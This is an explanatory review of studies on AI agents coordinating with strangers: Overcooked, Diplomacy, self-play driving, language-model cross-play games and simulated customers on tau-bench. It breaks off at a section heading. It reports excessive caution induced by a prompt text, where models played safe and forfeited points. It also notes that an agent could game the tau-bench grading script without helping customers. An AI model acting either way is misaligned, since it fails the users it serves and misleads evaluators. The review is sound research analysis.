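$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathcal{M}}\,J_m(\pi,\pi)$$

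Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of kitchens and $J_m$ is the expected score in kitchen $m$. They call this Cross-Environment Cooperation, or CEC.

Training in many kitchens may help prepare an agent for new people, even though its training partner is still a copy of itself. In a single kitchen, an agent can score well by memorising a route. Jha and colleagues found that some self-play agents always circled one layout clockwise and others anticlockwise, and the two kinds struggled to work together. The CEC agent trained in kitchens with pots in different places, so it had to learn to respond to where things were, and it could work with both kinds. It also needed a memory of the episode so far; versions without one failed to learn.

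In 100 new kitchens, agents that had trained in one layout, including Fictitious Co-Play agents, scored zero, while CEC agents still scored. A study with 80 people compared the methods in two of the original layouts. The CEC agent had not trained in either, while its main competitors had trained in the layout they played. The CEC agent still scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play, but lower than E3T, a self-play method that makes the partner act partly at random and trains the agent to predict the partner's moves.

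People nevertheless rated CEC agents as more adaptive and less frustrating than E3T agents, and collided with them less. Jha and colleagues think these facts are related. An agent that steps aside loses time, and one that goes along with a partner's poor plan loses points. Which agent is better depends on whether the developer cares more about how much soup the team makes or about the human partner's experience. A half-hour session with paid strangers can reveal this trade-off but can't show which agent people would choose to work with every day.

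The "new" test kitchens were also only partly new. The generator takes the walls of the five standard layouts, moves the pots, onions, plates and serving points, and sometimes rotates the result. The agent had therefore seen the walls many times, though not the arrangement of objects.

### Varying both

Jha and colleagues also varied partners and kitchens together by adding E3T's random partner to CEC. The average score with strangers in the five original layouts fell from 130.5 to 28.2. Varying both at once probably made the learning problem too noisy for the network size and training length they used.

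Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* with a method called Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). They first trained each partner by self-play across many kitchens and saved versions from early, middle and late in training. They then froze these partners and trained a new agent with a randomly chosen partner in a randomly chosen kitchen. The agent also had to predict the state of the game one step later. Doing this well requires anticipating the partner's move, so the task pushes the agent to model its partner.

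Zhang and colleagues used a simple foraging game to show what each kind of variety contributes. Two agents move on a grid with two goals, and they earn a reward only if both reach the same goal and stay there. The researchers kept some goal positions and some partners out of training.

- Fictitious Co-Play, which varies only the partner, failed when the goals were in new places. Plain self-play failed too.
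- CEC, which varies only the layout, coped with new places but lost performance with new partners. When both were new, it scored about half as much as CECP.

This qualifies the earlier result. In Jha and colleagues' toy game, where two agents had to reach different goals, CEC agents that had never met scored 0.93 in an unfamiliar layout, compared with about 0.96 for perfect play. Varying the layout was enough for strangers to coordinate in this game but not in the other. It discourages conventions tied to particular places, but not rules such as "meet at the goal nearer the top", which work wherever the goals are.

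In Overcooked, 73 people played one short episode with each of six agents, in one of the two layouts from the CEC study. CECP had the highest average score, and people rated it the most adaptive and least frustrating. A simple classifier could also use the agent's internal state to tell an unskilled, early-stage AI partner from a skilled, late-stage one, and its accuracy improved as the episode went on. When the nearest pot held one onion and another held two, the agent tended to drop its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, leaving the rest to the partner. With an unskilled partner, it more often filled the other pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

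E3T, which had outscored CEC with people, was not in this comparison, so the study does not show that CECP is the best method. Varied partners and kitchens also do not explain all of CECP's advantage, because its scores with strangers fell when the researchers removed the prediction exercise. Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that use Overcooked to study coordination with strangers. The game has six actions, one recipe and a score that both players want to raise. It is good for comparing training methods, but their ranking may not hold for a task where people disagree about the goal.

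### Staying close to human play

Some conventions are too particular for an agent to find by practising with artificial partners. An agent that invents its own way of communicating, for instance, will almost certainly not invent English. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to argue for keeping an agent's behaviour close to that found in human data while it learns.

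Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. All players move at once, and success almost always requires the support of players who are also rivals. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and signal their intentions only through their moves. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) trained an agent on more than 150,000 human games. Agents that only imitate people tend to play worse than the people they imitate, while agents that improve by self-play drift away from human habits. DORA, an agent that learned entirely by self-play, was superhuman in a two-player version of the game, where the guarantee for zero-sum games applies. In the seven-player game, it did poorly with anyone but copies of itself.

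Bakhtin and colleagues' method gives the agent a reason not to drift. It first trains a policy $\tau$ to imitate people and then looks for a policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$u(\pi)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$$

The first term is the expected score, given how the others play. The second is a penalty that grows as $\pi$ departs from human play, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. If $Q(a)$ is the estimated value of move $a$, the best policy for a single decision is

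$$\pi(a)\propto\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, and B is worth 0.05 more than A. The agent plays B about 15% of the time with $\lambda=0.1$ and about 94% of the time with $\lambda=0.01$. If people almost never make a move, $\tau(a)$ is tiny, and the agent will choose that move only if its advantage is much larger.

The resulting agent, Diplodocus, models the other players as a mixture with different values of $\lambda$, some sticking closely to human habits and others calculating more. It uses a small $\lambda$ for its own moves, so it plays to win while predicting human-like play from the others.

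The researchers ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people and four agents. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people knew an agent was present but not which player it was. Each agent played 50 games. Seven equally good players would each average about 14%.

| Agent | Role of human data in training | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Human anchor, stronger setting | 27% | 1 |
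| Diplodocus-Low | Human anchor, weaker setting | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Practice against imitations of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

The margins of error were 3 to 4 points. Diplodocus's lead over DORA was much larger than that, but its lead over BRBot was not. BRBot did clearly worse in a separate test among AI agents, though, scoring 18% compared with 28% and 29% for Diplodocus. BRBot also used human data, and its training resembles that of the clone-trained cook in Overcooked. The tournament therefore supports using human data more strongly than it supports Diplodocus's way of using it. Bakhtin and colleagues say their results do not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players.

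The participants came from Diplomacy mailing lists and a Diplomacy website and ranged from beginners to experts, so they were more like the people an agent would meet in deployment than most paid volunteers are. The researchers paid them by the hour rather than by result, to discourage collusion, so the study doesn't show how the agent would do among players with money at stake. The method also needs a large record of people doing the task, and few tasks outside popular games have one.

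### Driving without human drivers

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) used self-play to train a driving policy in a simulator called Gigaflow, without any human driving data. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) gives the policy's best-known result as more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a vehicle crashed or left the road. Driving seems a difficult test for self-play because it involves many strangers and conventions, and a misunderstanding can kill someone. The result therefore suggests that human data is not always essential for learning to coordinate with others.

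The "copies" in Gigaflow were not very alike, which is probably part of the explanation. One network controlled every road user, but *SHRED* (2026) explains that extra input variables made its behaviour vary. According to *TerraZero* (2026), the training also randomised the driving conditions. Gigaflow therefore varied both the population and the environment within one training run, much as in CECP. Its result supports the claim that variety can replace human data more strongly than the claim that plain self-play is enough.

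Self-play also exposes agents to more dangerous situations than driving logs do, since people seldom crash and the logs contain few near misses. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) points out that agents that are still learning create many critical situations for one another, and that those situations change as the agents improve.

The task itself probably helps as well. Drivers mostly want to reach their own destinations without hitting anyone, whereas the cooks have to produce something together. A driver can see where another car is and how fast it is moving, which is grounded information in the sense of the Cat and Dog game. Slowing down is often like removing the wall in that game, because it loses a little time but is reasonably safe with most partners. In Overcooked, no response to a cook who is going round the wrong way loses so little. These reasons are plausible but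 untested, since none of these driving papers compares tasks in this way.

The 3 million kilometres also come from an evaluation in self-play, so they show that the policy is very reliable among road users that run the same network, but not that it is reliable among people. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained purely for reward can behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with human drivers. Its remedy resembles the Diplomacy anchor. The agent still learns by self-play, but a model of human driving gives it extra reward for human-like behaviour. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) appears from its title to make a similar compromise. *TerraZero*, however, argues that imitation can stop an agent from exploring beyond recorded driving. That is a real drawback if the recordings contain few emergencies, but a policy that handles emergencies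 well can still confuse the driver behind it on an ordinary street.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes an attempt to reproduce the Gigaflow results in a different simulator, in the hope of putting such a policy on the roads of Tartu, Estonia. The resulting policies did not perform as well as the original. The paper also examines which traffic rules they learned and where they drove differently from people. Those differences matter more in Tartu than in the simulator, where every other road user has learned to drive in the same way.

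## Do language-model agents coordinate with agents built by others?

A driving policy trained by self-play learns its habits from copies of itself. Language models from different companies, by contrast, learn first from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it the same, so they could share conventions without having trained together. Hayler and colleagues tested how well this helps them coordinate, using cooperative games small enough that failures are fairly easy to explain.

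### Nine small games

The language-model agents were of two kinds. A text agent reads the rules, its role and the game so far, and chooses one action at a time. A code agent reads only the rules and writes a Python program that can play both roles. The models had no practice at the games, but the prompts explained how cross-play works and told the models to aim for high scores in it.

- In Cat and Dog and two versions of Tiny Hanabi, one player has to signal a hidden fact to the other.
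- In two versions of Ad-Hoc Conventions, the players face a similar task for ten rounds and learn the right answer after each one, so they can build up a code as they go.
- In Narrow Tunnel and Brittle Bridge, one player has to wait while the other crosses.
- In Matrix Game and Permuted Levers, the players choose at the same time and score well only if their choices fit together.

Narrow Tunnel is based on a real incident, shown in a 2024 video, in which two Waymo cars met at a narrow passage and each waited for the other to go first. Yielding works well with human drivers, who usually go first when given the chance, but two cars that both yield block each other.

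OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast played all nine games as text agents, each with a copy of itself. Hayler and colleagues describe the failure rates as high in seven of the games, where they ranged from 4% (Grok in Ad-Hoc Conventions) to 53% (Grok in Cat and Dog). They count even 4% as high because they thought games this simple should produce almost no failures. These results come from self-play, so they show that the models have trouble even with a copy, but they don't measure how much worse the models do with an unfamiliar partner.

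A text agent can fail to coordinate with a copy of itself because it makes each choice anew. Each model faced the same Cat and Dog situation 100 times. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking consistently turned on the light regardless of which animal was there, so Bob could not use the light to identify the animal.

A code agent avoids this problem because it writes Alice's and Bob's rules together. Its programs perform very well when paired with themselves, which makes the drop in performance with unfamiliar partners easier to see. The averages below cover programs from five models.

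| Game | Best possible score | Score from always playing safe | Program with itself | Two programs from one model | Programs from different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 10 | 5 | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 100 | 50 | 96.33 | 76.19 | 25.49 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 10 | 8 | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 10 | 8 | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 |

In three of these games, programs paired with another model's programs would have scored more by always playing safe. A company that tested only its own models could have missed the problem. In Cat and Dog, programs that Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote on separate occasions scored a perfect 10 with each other but averaged −1.63 with other models' programs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was less consistent, and its separately written programs averaged −7.50 with each other.

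### Two "natural" conventions

The models' written reasoning shows how the clashes arise. In one game of Cat and Dog, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote, "There is no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", and noted that removing the wall would guarantee 5 points. It still turned the light on for a cat, reasoning that an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 called the opposite rule natural, because a light coming on is like a warning and so should mean a dog. It didn't consider quitting for half a point.

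Code agents often look for a rule in the order of the words. Some paired "cat" with "on" because they listed each first in its pair. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which pairs "cat" with "off". Alphabetical order depends on the language, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German. In Narrow Tunnel, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program in which the player heading right waits, and GPT-5.2 wrote one in which that player goes first. If Claude's program heads right and GPT's heads left, both wait.

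A model's written reasoning does not always reliably show why it made a choice. Changing the wording of the game is a better test, because researchers can count the choices, and a player who reasoned only from the payoffs, which stay the same, would play every version alike. When they replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red and a blue light, GPT models removed the wall more often, while two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, did so less often. Qwen3-14B also quit more often as Alice, and translating the game into German strengthened this tendency.

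### Playing with a known copy

A model that tends toward one convention should at least be able to rely on it with a copy of itself. Hayler and colleagues therefore told the text agents that their partner was an identical instance of the same model. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned the light on for both animals. The prompt made the model more willing to rely on a shared code but did not provide one.

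*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* also told models that their counterparts were copies, with better results in two-player games. It scored each result from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the Nash equilibrium. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven types of game. But in games that rewarded players for choosing different actions, several open models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5. Two copies that reason alike tend to make the same choice, which helps them match but makes it harder to choose different actions. In Cat and Dog, the players instead have different jobs and need a consistent code between them.

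The study had no comparison group of models that believed they were playing strangers, so it cannot show how much it helped models to know they were playing a copy. The team games excluded the two commercial models because of the cost, so the poor team results come only from open models of 14 billion parameters or fewer, which are small by current standards.

### More capable models are not reliably better

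In the original Cat and Dog game, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think found the best policy for playing with strangers, which is to remove the wall as Alice and to quit as Bob if he sees only a light. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters, did much worse.

Longer reasoning also had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort, because when it reasoned for longer it more often assumed a shared convention that did not exist. Newer models scored higher with more reasoning, though the gains varied widely.

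| Model playing Alice | Removes the wall, low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is more capable than GPT-5.2 but removed the wall far less often. A new version can also improve. In a small later test, Gemini 3.1 Pro played Alice with four partners and scored exactly 5 with each, the score for removing the wall, whereas Gemini 3 Pro had stuck to its light convention. Developers can't assume that an upgrade will leave an agent's behaviour towards strangers unchanged.

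### A shared text of principles

Other-Play and off-belief learning depend on developers agreeing on how to train their agents. Hayler and colleagues propose a counterpart for language models called a coordination-friendly definition, a short text of general principles that developers add to their agents' prompts. The handwritten version instructs an agent to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. The agent checks for this by considering whether an equivalent signal would have worked just as well, or whether the two players could have swapped roles.

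In Cat and Dog, pairings of four models as text agents had average scores ranging from −1 to 7 points without the text. With it, all 16 pairings scored exactly 5 in every game, though each pairing played only five games. Showing the models examples of good coordination from three other games worked much less well. Among code agents from different models, the text raised the average score from −0.51 to 4.46.

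Elsewhere the text helped less, and sometimes it did harm. As text agents playing with copies, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 had averaged 96 and 83 points in Ad-Hoc Conventions. With the text, both scored 50, because they played it safe in every round and never developed a code. In Brittle Bridge, Grok's failure rate rose from 14% to 30% as each player waited for the other to step on. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the score for code agents from different models fell from 9.53 to 7.10, probably because the text discouraged them from using a code they already shared. Hayler and colleagues consider excessive caution preferable to misplaced confidence. That is reasonable when a misunderstanding would do serious harm, but less so when partners will work together for a long time.

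An automated search for a better text used GPT-5.4 to propose changes and kept the versions that improved cross-play among Grok's programs in Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge. The winning text is one sentence advising actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have. When Grok played as a text agent, this sentence helped it more than the handwritten text did. It also modestly improved cross-play between other models. Neither text improved scores in a small version of Hanabi.

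The proposal depends on separate companies adopting the same text, and the published tests gave it to both players. In the game Cat and Dog, if only Alice has the text, she removes the wall, and almost any Bob can then name the animal without prior agreement. If only Bob has the text and Alice signals the animal in code, he should quit for half a point, even if he would have guessed her code correctly. In games where someone has to go first, one company's rule is useful only if the other company's agent follows a compatible one.

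### Mixed teams in longer games

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results from full Hanabi in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*. They tested 17 language models, mostly in teams of copies. For cross-play they chose two models with clearly different scores. Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points out of 25 with its own copies, and o4-mini averaged 11.3. They then put one Grok-3-mini in teams with one to four copies of o4-mini. On average, the mixed teams scored between the two models' self-play scores. When Grok-3-mini took only one turn in five, scores rose by about 1.7 points. By contrast, the self-play Hanabi agents described earlier lost most of their points with unfamiliar partners.

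Ramesh and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because it covers one pair of models, with ten games per team size. All the players also worked from the same instructions, which required them to keep notes on what each teammate knew and rate every legal move. Agents from separate developers would not normally share such a procedure. A team that lost all its lives kept its points, whereas most earlier work on coordination with strangers scores such a game as zero.

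Hayler and colleagues object that the study's best results relied on software that worked out which cards each player could be holding. This is true of the highest scores, but the players in the cross-play test had to work it out themselves. A more important explanation may be that the models have few shared conventions to lose when they change partners. Off-belief learning earned nearly 21 points in two-player Hanabi without any conventions, so models that score 11 to 15 are still missing points that sound reasoning alone could earn. Neither study tested this explanation.

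Conventions still caused failures in the small version of Hanabi, where the team had only one life. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1" to show GPT-5.2 that a new card was playable, but the hint also covered an older card that had become useless. GPT-5.2 followed a rule common among human players, that partners hint only at cards worth playing, and played the older card, which ended the game with a score of zero.

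*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) uses a much longer game, ALEM, in which three agents explore a randomly generated world, gather resources, trade, build and fight. A single agent can complete some tasks, but others need two or three agents to act at the same moment, or one agent to finish what another has just started. The benchmark scores the two kinds separately.

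Thirteen models, each playing in teams with copies of itself, earned about 6% of the available reward on average. Models that did well on individual tasks did not always do well on joint ones. On the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 earned 11.8% of the reward for individual tasks, second only to Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 4.2% of the reward for joint tasks.

The researchers then formed six mixed teams and compared each team's reward with the average its three models earned when teamed with copies of themselves. The table shows the percentage of the joint-task reward each team earned on the hardest setting, calculated from the published scores and differences.

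| Warrior, forager, miner | Each model with its own copies | Average | Mixed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 4 31B | 3.2, 9.5, 8.8 | 7.2 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B | 17.5, 4.2, 8.8 | 10.2 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6 27B | 17.5, 4.2, 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 27B | 4.2, 8.8, 7.2 | 6.7 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 4 31B | 17.5, 9.5, 8.8 | 11.9 | 5.0 |
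| Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 4 31B, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.5, 8.8, 17.5 | 11.9 | 8.6 |

Every mixed team scored below its average, typically by about a third. On individual tasks, five of the six teams scored slightly above their average, so mixing models did not make the agents worse at everything.

The result conflicts with the Hanabi study less than it seems to, because the two studies measure success differently. Ramesh and colleagues asked whether a mixed team scored between its weaker and stronger members, and three of the six ALEM teams did. Two others fell below their weakest member's level by half a point or less, which means little with ten runs per team. An average may also be too demanding a target, because one weak agent can spoil a task that needs three agents at once, even if the agents' habits don't clash.

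The fifth team is harder to explain in this way. It scored 5.0, although its weakest model scored 8.8 when teamed with its own copies. When the three models swapped roles, the score rose to 8.6, so part of the loss came from which model had which role. Tessera and colleagues suggest that mixed teams may also have to reconcile different habits of communicating and planning. The agents could message each other, and when this was disabled, Gemini's score with its own copies fell from 17.5 to 5.3. But models used messages differently. About 36% of Gemini's messages dealt with timing, compared with 22% of Gemma 4 31B's.

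### Negotiating with unfamiliar characters

In all these team games, the players gain from one another's success. The Concordia contest instead tested agents whose interests only partly matched those of their co-players. The settings were haggling, organising workers, choosing a pub with friends, forming a state and taking part in a reality show. A separate program, the game master, decided the outcome of each attempted action.

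Entrants could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers ranked their agents on scenarios they had kept back, then had the top five play one another. Smith and colleagues report that some agents did moderately well in negotiation but struggled to persuade others or enforce a norm. An agent can succeed at haggling by finding a price that suits both sides, but to enforce a norm it has to change what someone else is willing to do.

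The contest provides little evidence about agents from different companies, because entrants did not supply their own language models. They wrote the code around a model, such as its memory and how it processed observations. The organisers set this limit so that a bigger budget would not buy a better model. Differences between entries therefore reflected their designs. The underlying models also date from 2024 and are now old.

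### When strangers reach the same answer

Much of the disagreement among these studies probably arises because some games, including both Narrow Tunnel and Cat and Dog, are decided by one arbitrary choice. A Hanabi team, by contrast, makes dozens of moves, many of which are good whoever the partner is, and can usually survive a misunderstanding if it has lives left.

Shared training text helps when it suggests a single answer. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, two codes for matching cards to actions are equally good, so a method such as Other-Play takes the safe 8 points. Code agents from different models averaged 9.53 because nearly all of them matched card 1 with action A and card 2 with action C. Text agents also did well in Hint-Guess, where one player shows a card to indicate which of the partner's cards is the target. In the hardest games, which require working out what a partner would have done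 otherwise, four models playing with one another chose the hint a person would choose 94% of the time. But shared text can suggest more than one answer. In another game, agents could agree on the lever with a slightly higher payoff or the one marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff.

The instructions that researchers give agents also affect how well they coordinate. In ALEM, Gemma 4 31B earned 8.8% of the joint-task reward when its prompts explained the coordination rules and marked which targets needed help, but 0.7% when they gave only the rules of the game that ALEM builds on. A deployed agent that meets another company's agent may not be told what the two must do together, or even what the other agent's goal is.

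Repeated turns let partners repair a misunderstanding, but only if at least one of them notices it and adapts. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, Grok's programs typically matched signals to answers in the order the prompt listed them, and Gemini's did so alphabetically. DeepSeek V3.2's programs used one signal for "same answer as last time" and another for "changed". Each pair saw the right answer after every round, so a flexible partner could have worked out the other's convention within a few rounds, but programs that never revised their own could repeat the same mistake ten times.

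## Do simulated users predict how an agent will fare with real ones?

A company can't let an unfinished agent practise on its customers, so it usually has a language model play the customer instead. Such a user simulator is cheap and can make the same request a hundred times. The developer hopes that an agent that does well with simulated customers will also do well with real ones. Two studies from 2026 checked this on the same test by replacing the simulator with people.

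### How τ-bench works

That test comes from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*. It has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The shop has a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has tools that look things up in the database or change it, and a written company policy to follow. Each task runs in three steps:

1. A language model receives a private instruction with the customer's identity, wishes and sometimes mood.
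2. The simulated customer and the agent exchange messages. The agent can use its tools at any point, but the customer sees only the messages.
3. When the customer ends the conversation, a script compares the final database with the one correct outcome. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any facts the customer needed.

In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The policy allows a delivered order only one return or exchange. The agent passes if the return of the bottle is the only change to the database and its messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The score is

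$$r=r_{\text{action}}\times r_{\text{output}}$$

where each part is 0 or 1, so a correct refund with a missing figure scores nothing.

Scoring agents with a script is fast and needs no human judge, but every task must have exactly one right ending. Yao and colleagues reworded the instructions until they found no ambiguity, and ran each shop task more than 40 times to look for problems. The script can still pass an agent that broke the rules, for instance by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

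OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of passing the same task eight times in a row was below 25%. The request and the database were identical each time, so the failures came from chance differences in what the agent and the simulated customer wrote. Yao and colleagues also noticed that the simulated customer could be careless, as when it accepted a lamp the agent recommended and didn't check its features. They argued that real customers vary in skill too, and that a good agent should cope with all of them. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show that simulated customers are careless in the same ways or as often as real ones.

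The customer in τ-bench has no tools. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor, τ²-bench, with telephone-support tasks where the customer can also act, as people do when troubleshooting a device with a helpline.

### Putting people in the customer's place

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks. Three people attempted each task, always with an agent that ran on GPT-5.2. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent, and compared the customers' behaviour on four dimensions:

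- **Communication style** covers the length and politeness of messages and how much they vary.
- **Information pattern** covers how much the customer reveals and how early.
- **Clarification** covers questions, objections and expressions of doubt or certainty.
- **Error reaction** covers signs of frustration, accusations and changes of approach.

Each dimension averages several simple measures. If a measure has the value $M$ for a simulator and $H$ for people, its score is

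$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100$$

which is 100 when the two are equal. GPT-4o, for example, used polite words in 49.0% of its messages as a customer, compared with 15.3% for people, which gives a score of 48. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7.

The User-Sim Index combines the four dimensions with two other scores:

$$\text{USI}=\frac{D_1+D_2+D_3+D_4+E+100(1-C)}{6}$$

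$D_1$ to $D_4$ are the behaviour scores. $E$ measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's in a questionnaire after the conversation. The calibration error $C$ measures how far the agent's success rates with the simulator differ from those with people on tasks of similar difficulty.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Groups of participants scored 92.7 when the researchers compared them with one another. The gap was largest on communication style, where DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 45.1 and the participants scored 87.4.

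Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers put the agent in an "easy mode". The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most helpful ones. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier but doesn't have the order number. The person playing this customer gave only a name and postcode at first, then a user ID, and later couldn't say which order it was, so the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number and confirmed every detail of the refund within three turns.

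More capable models were not reliably more lifelike. In OpenAI's GPT series, the index mostly rose with capability, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. But Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. A likely reason is that companies train these models to be clear, patient and helpful, which makes them better assistants but less like a customer typing on a phone to get a refund.

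Models tuned to imitate people did not solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues tested four, at least three of them small, which scored between 46.9 and 67.2. UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent instead of playing the user. The GPT-5.2 agent succeeded less often with these four models than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

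Prompting GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors did not help either. On 50 tasks, the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but the share that expressed uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. This test used one prompt and one model, so a different prompt might do better.

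A simulator with a high index does not necessarily predict success well. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3, yet its calibration error was 0.081, the same as the error between groups of people. DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the highest index, had an error of 0.119. A developer who only wants to estimate the success rate should therefore check the calibration error separately. The behaviour scores are also rough. For example, the error-reaction dimension counts words such as "instead" and "useless" in all of the customer's messages, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake.

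The script that grades τ-bench also predicted people's opinions poorly. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the script marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as passes. The participants were not always right, since a customer may not notice a refund to the wrong card. But a company that trains an agent only to satisfy the script could easily raise the agent's score without making customers any happier.

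### The same test in four countries

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used only 18 of the shop tasks but compared different groups of people. The researchers recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups, and each person attempted four tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o. They removed the customers' names and personalities from the instructions so that participants would write as they normally do.

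The agent succeeded in 45.2% of tasks with US participants overall, 50.6% with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained statistically significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 of the Black participants were in that age group. Because the study recruited by race and dialect together, it cannot show how much of the gap is due to dialect. Among people aged 18 to 34, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

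A test with one simulated customer produces a single success rate and gives no sign of which of these groups it fits.

To measure how well the simulator stood in for each group, Seshadri and colleagues adapted the calibration error, which researchers normally use to check whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. They sorted tasks into difficulty levels and calculated

$$C=\sum_i w_i\,|h_i-s_i|$$

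where $w_i$ is the share of the human conversations at level $i$, $h_i$ is the agent's success rate with people at that level, and $s_i$ is its success rate with simulated customers. Zhou and colleagues use nearly the same measure. An invented example shows why it is more informative than a comparison of averages.

| Task difficulty | Share of conversations | Success with simulator | Success with people | Difference |
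|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 30% | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Moderate | 40% | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Easy | 30% | 90% | 90% | 0 points |
| **Overall** | | **54%** | **54%** | |

The overall success rates are identical because the simulator underestimates success on hard tasks and overestimates it on moderate ones, and these errors cancel out. The calibration error instead adds the sizes of the errors, which gives 0.3 × 20 + 0.4 × 15 + 0.3 × 0 = 12 points.

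In the study with real users, the simulator's error was 15.1 points for US participants overall and 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. It was largest, at 20.3, for speakers of African American Vernacular English, whom the agent also served worst.

Attempts to reduce the simulation's error by changing the prompt helped for some groups and backfired for others. Making the simulated customer less polite reduced the error for Indian participants and for speakers of African American Vernacular English, but increased it for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the customer an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the Kenyan equivalent increased it for Kenyans by 8.6 points.

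The choice of simulator also changed the agent's score. On all 115 shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent throughout, the results were:

| Model that played the customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

A company could therefore report an improvement of almost nine points by simulating users with a newer model, without changing its agent. Seshadri and colleagues can't tell how much of the difference comes from the newer model's ability and how much from the benchmark being in its training data.

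These figures are not comparable with the 45.2% for US participants, because the 18 tasks in the human study were harder on average. With GPT-4o as the customer, the agent succeeded in 50.0% of those tasks, so the overall gap between simulated and human customers was about five points.

### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

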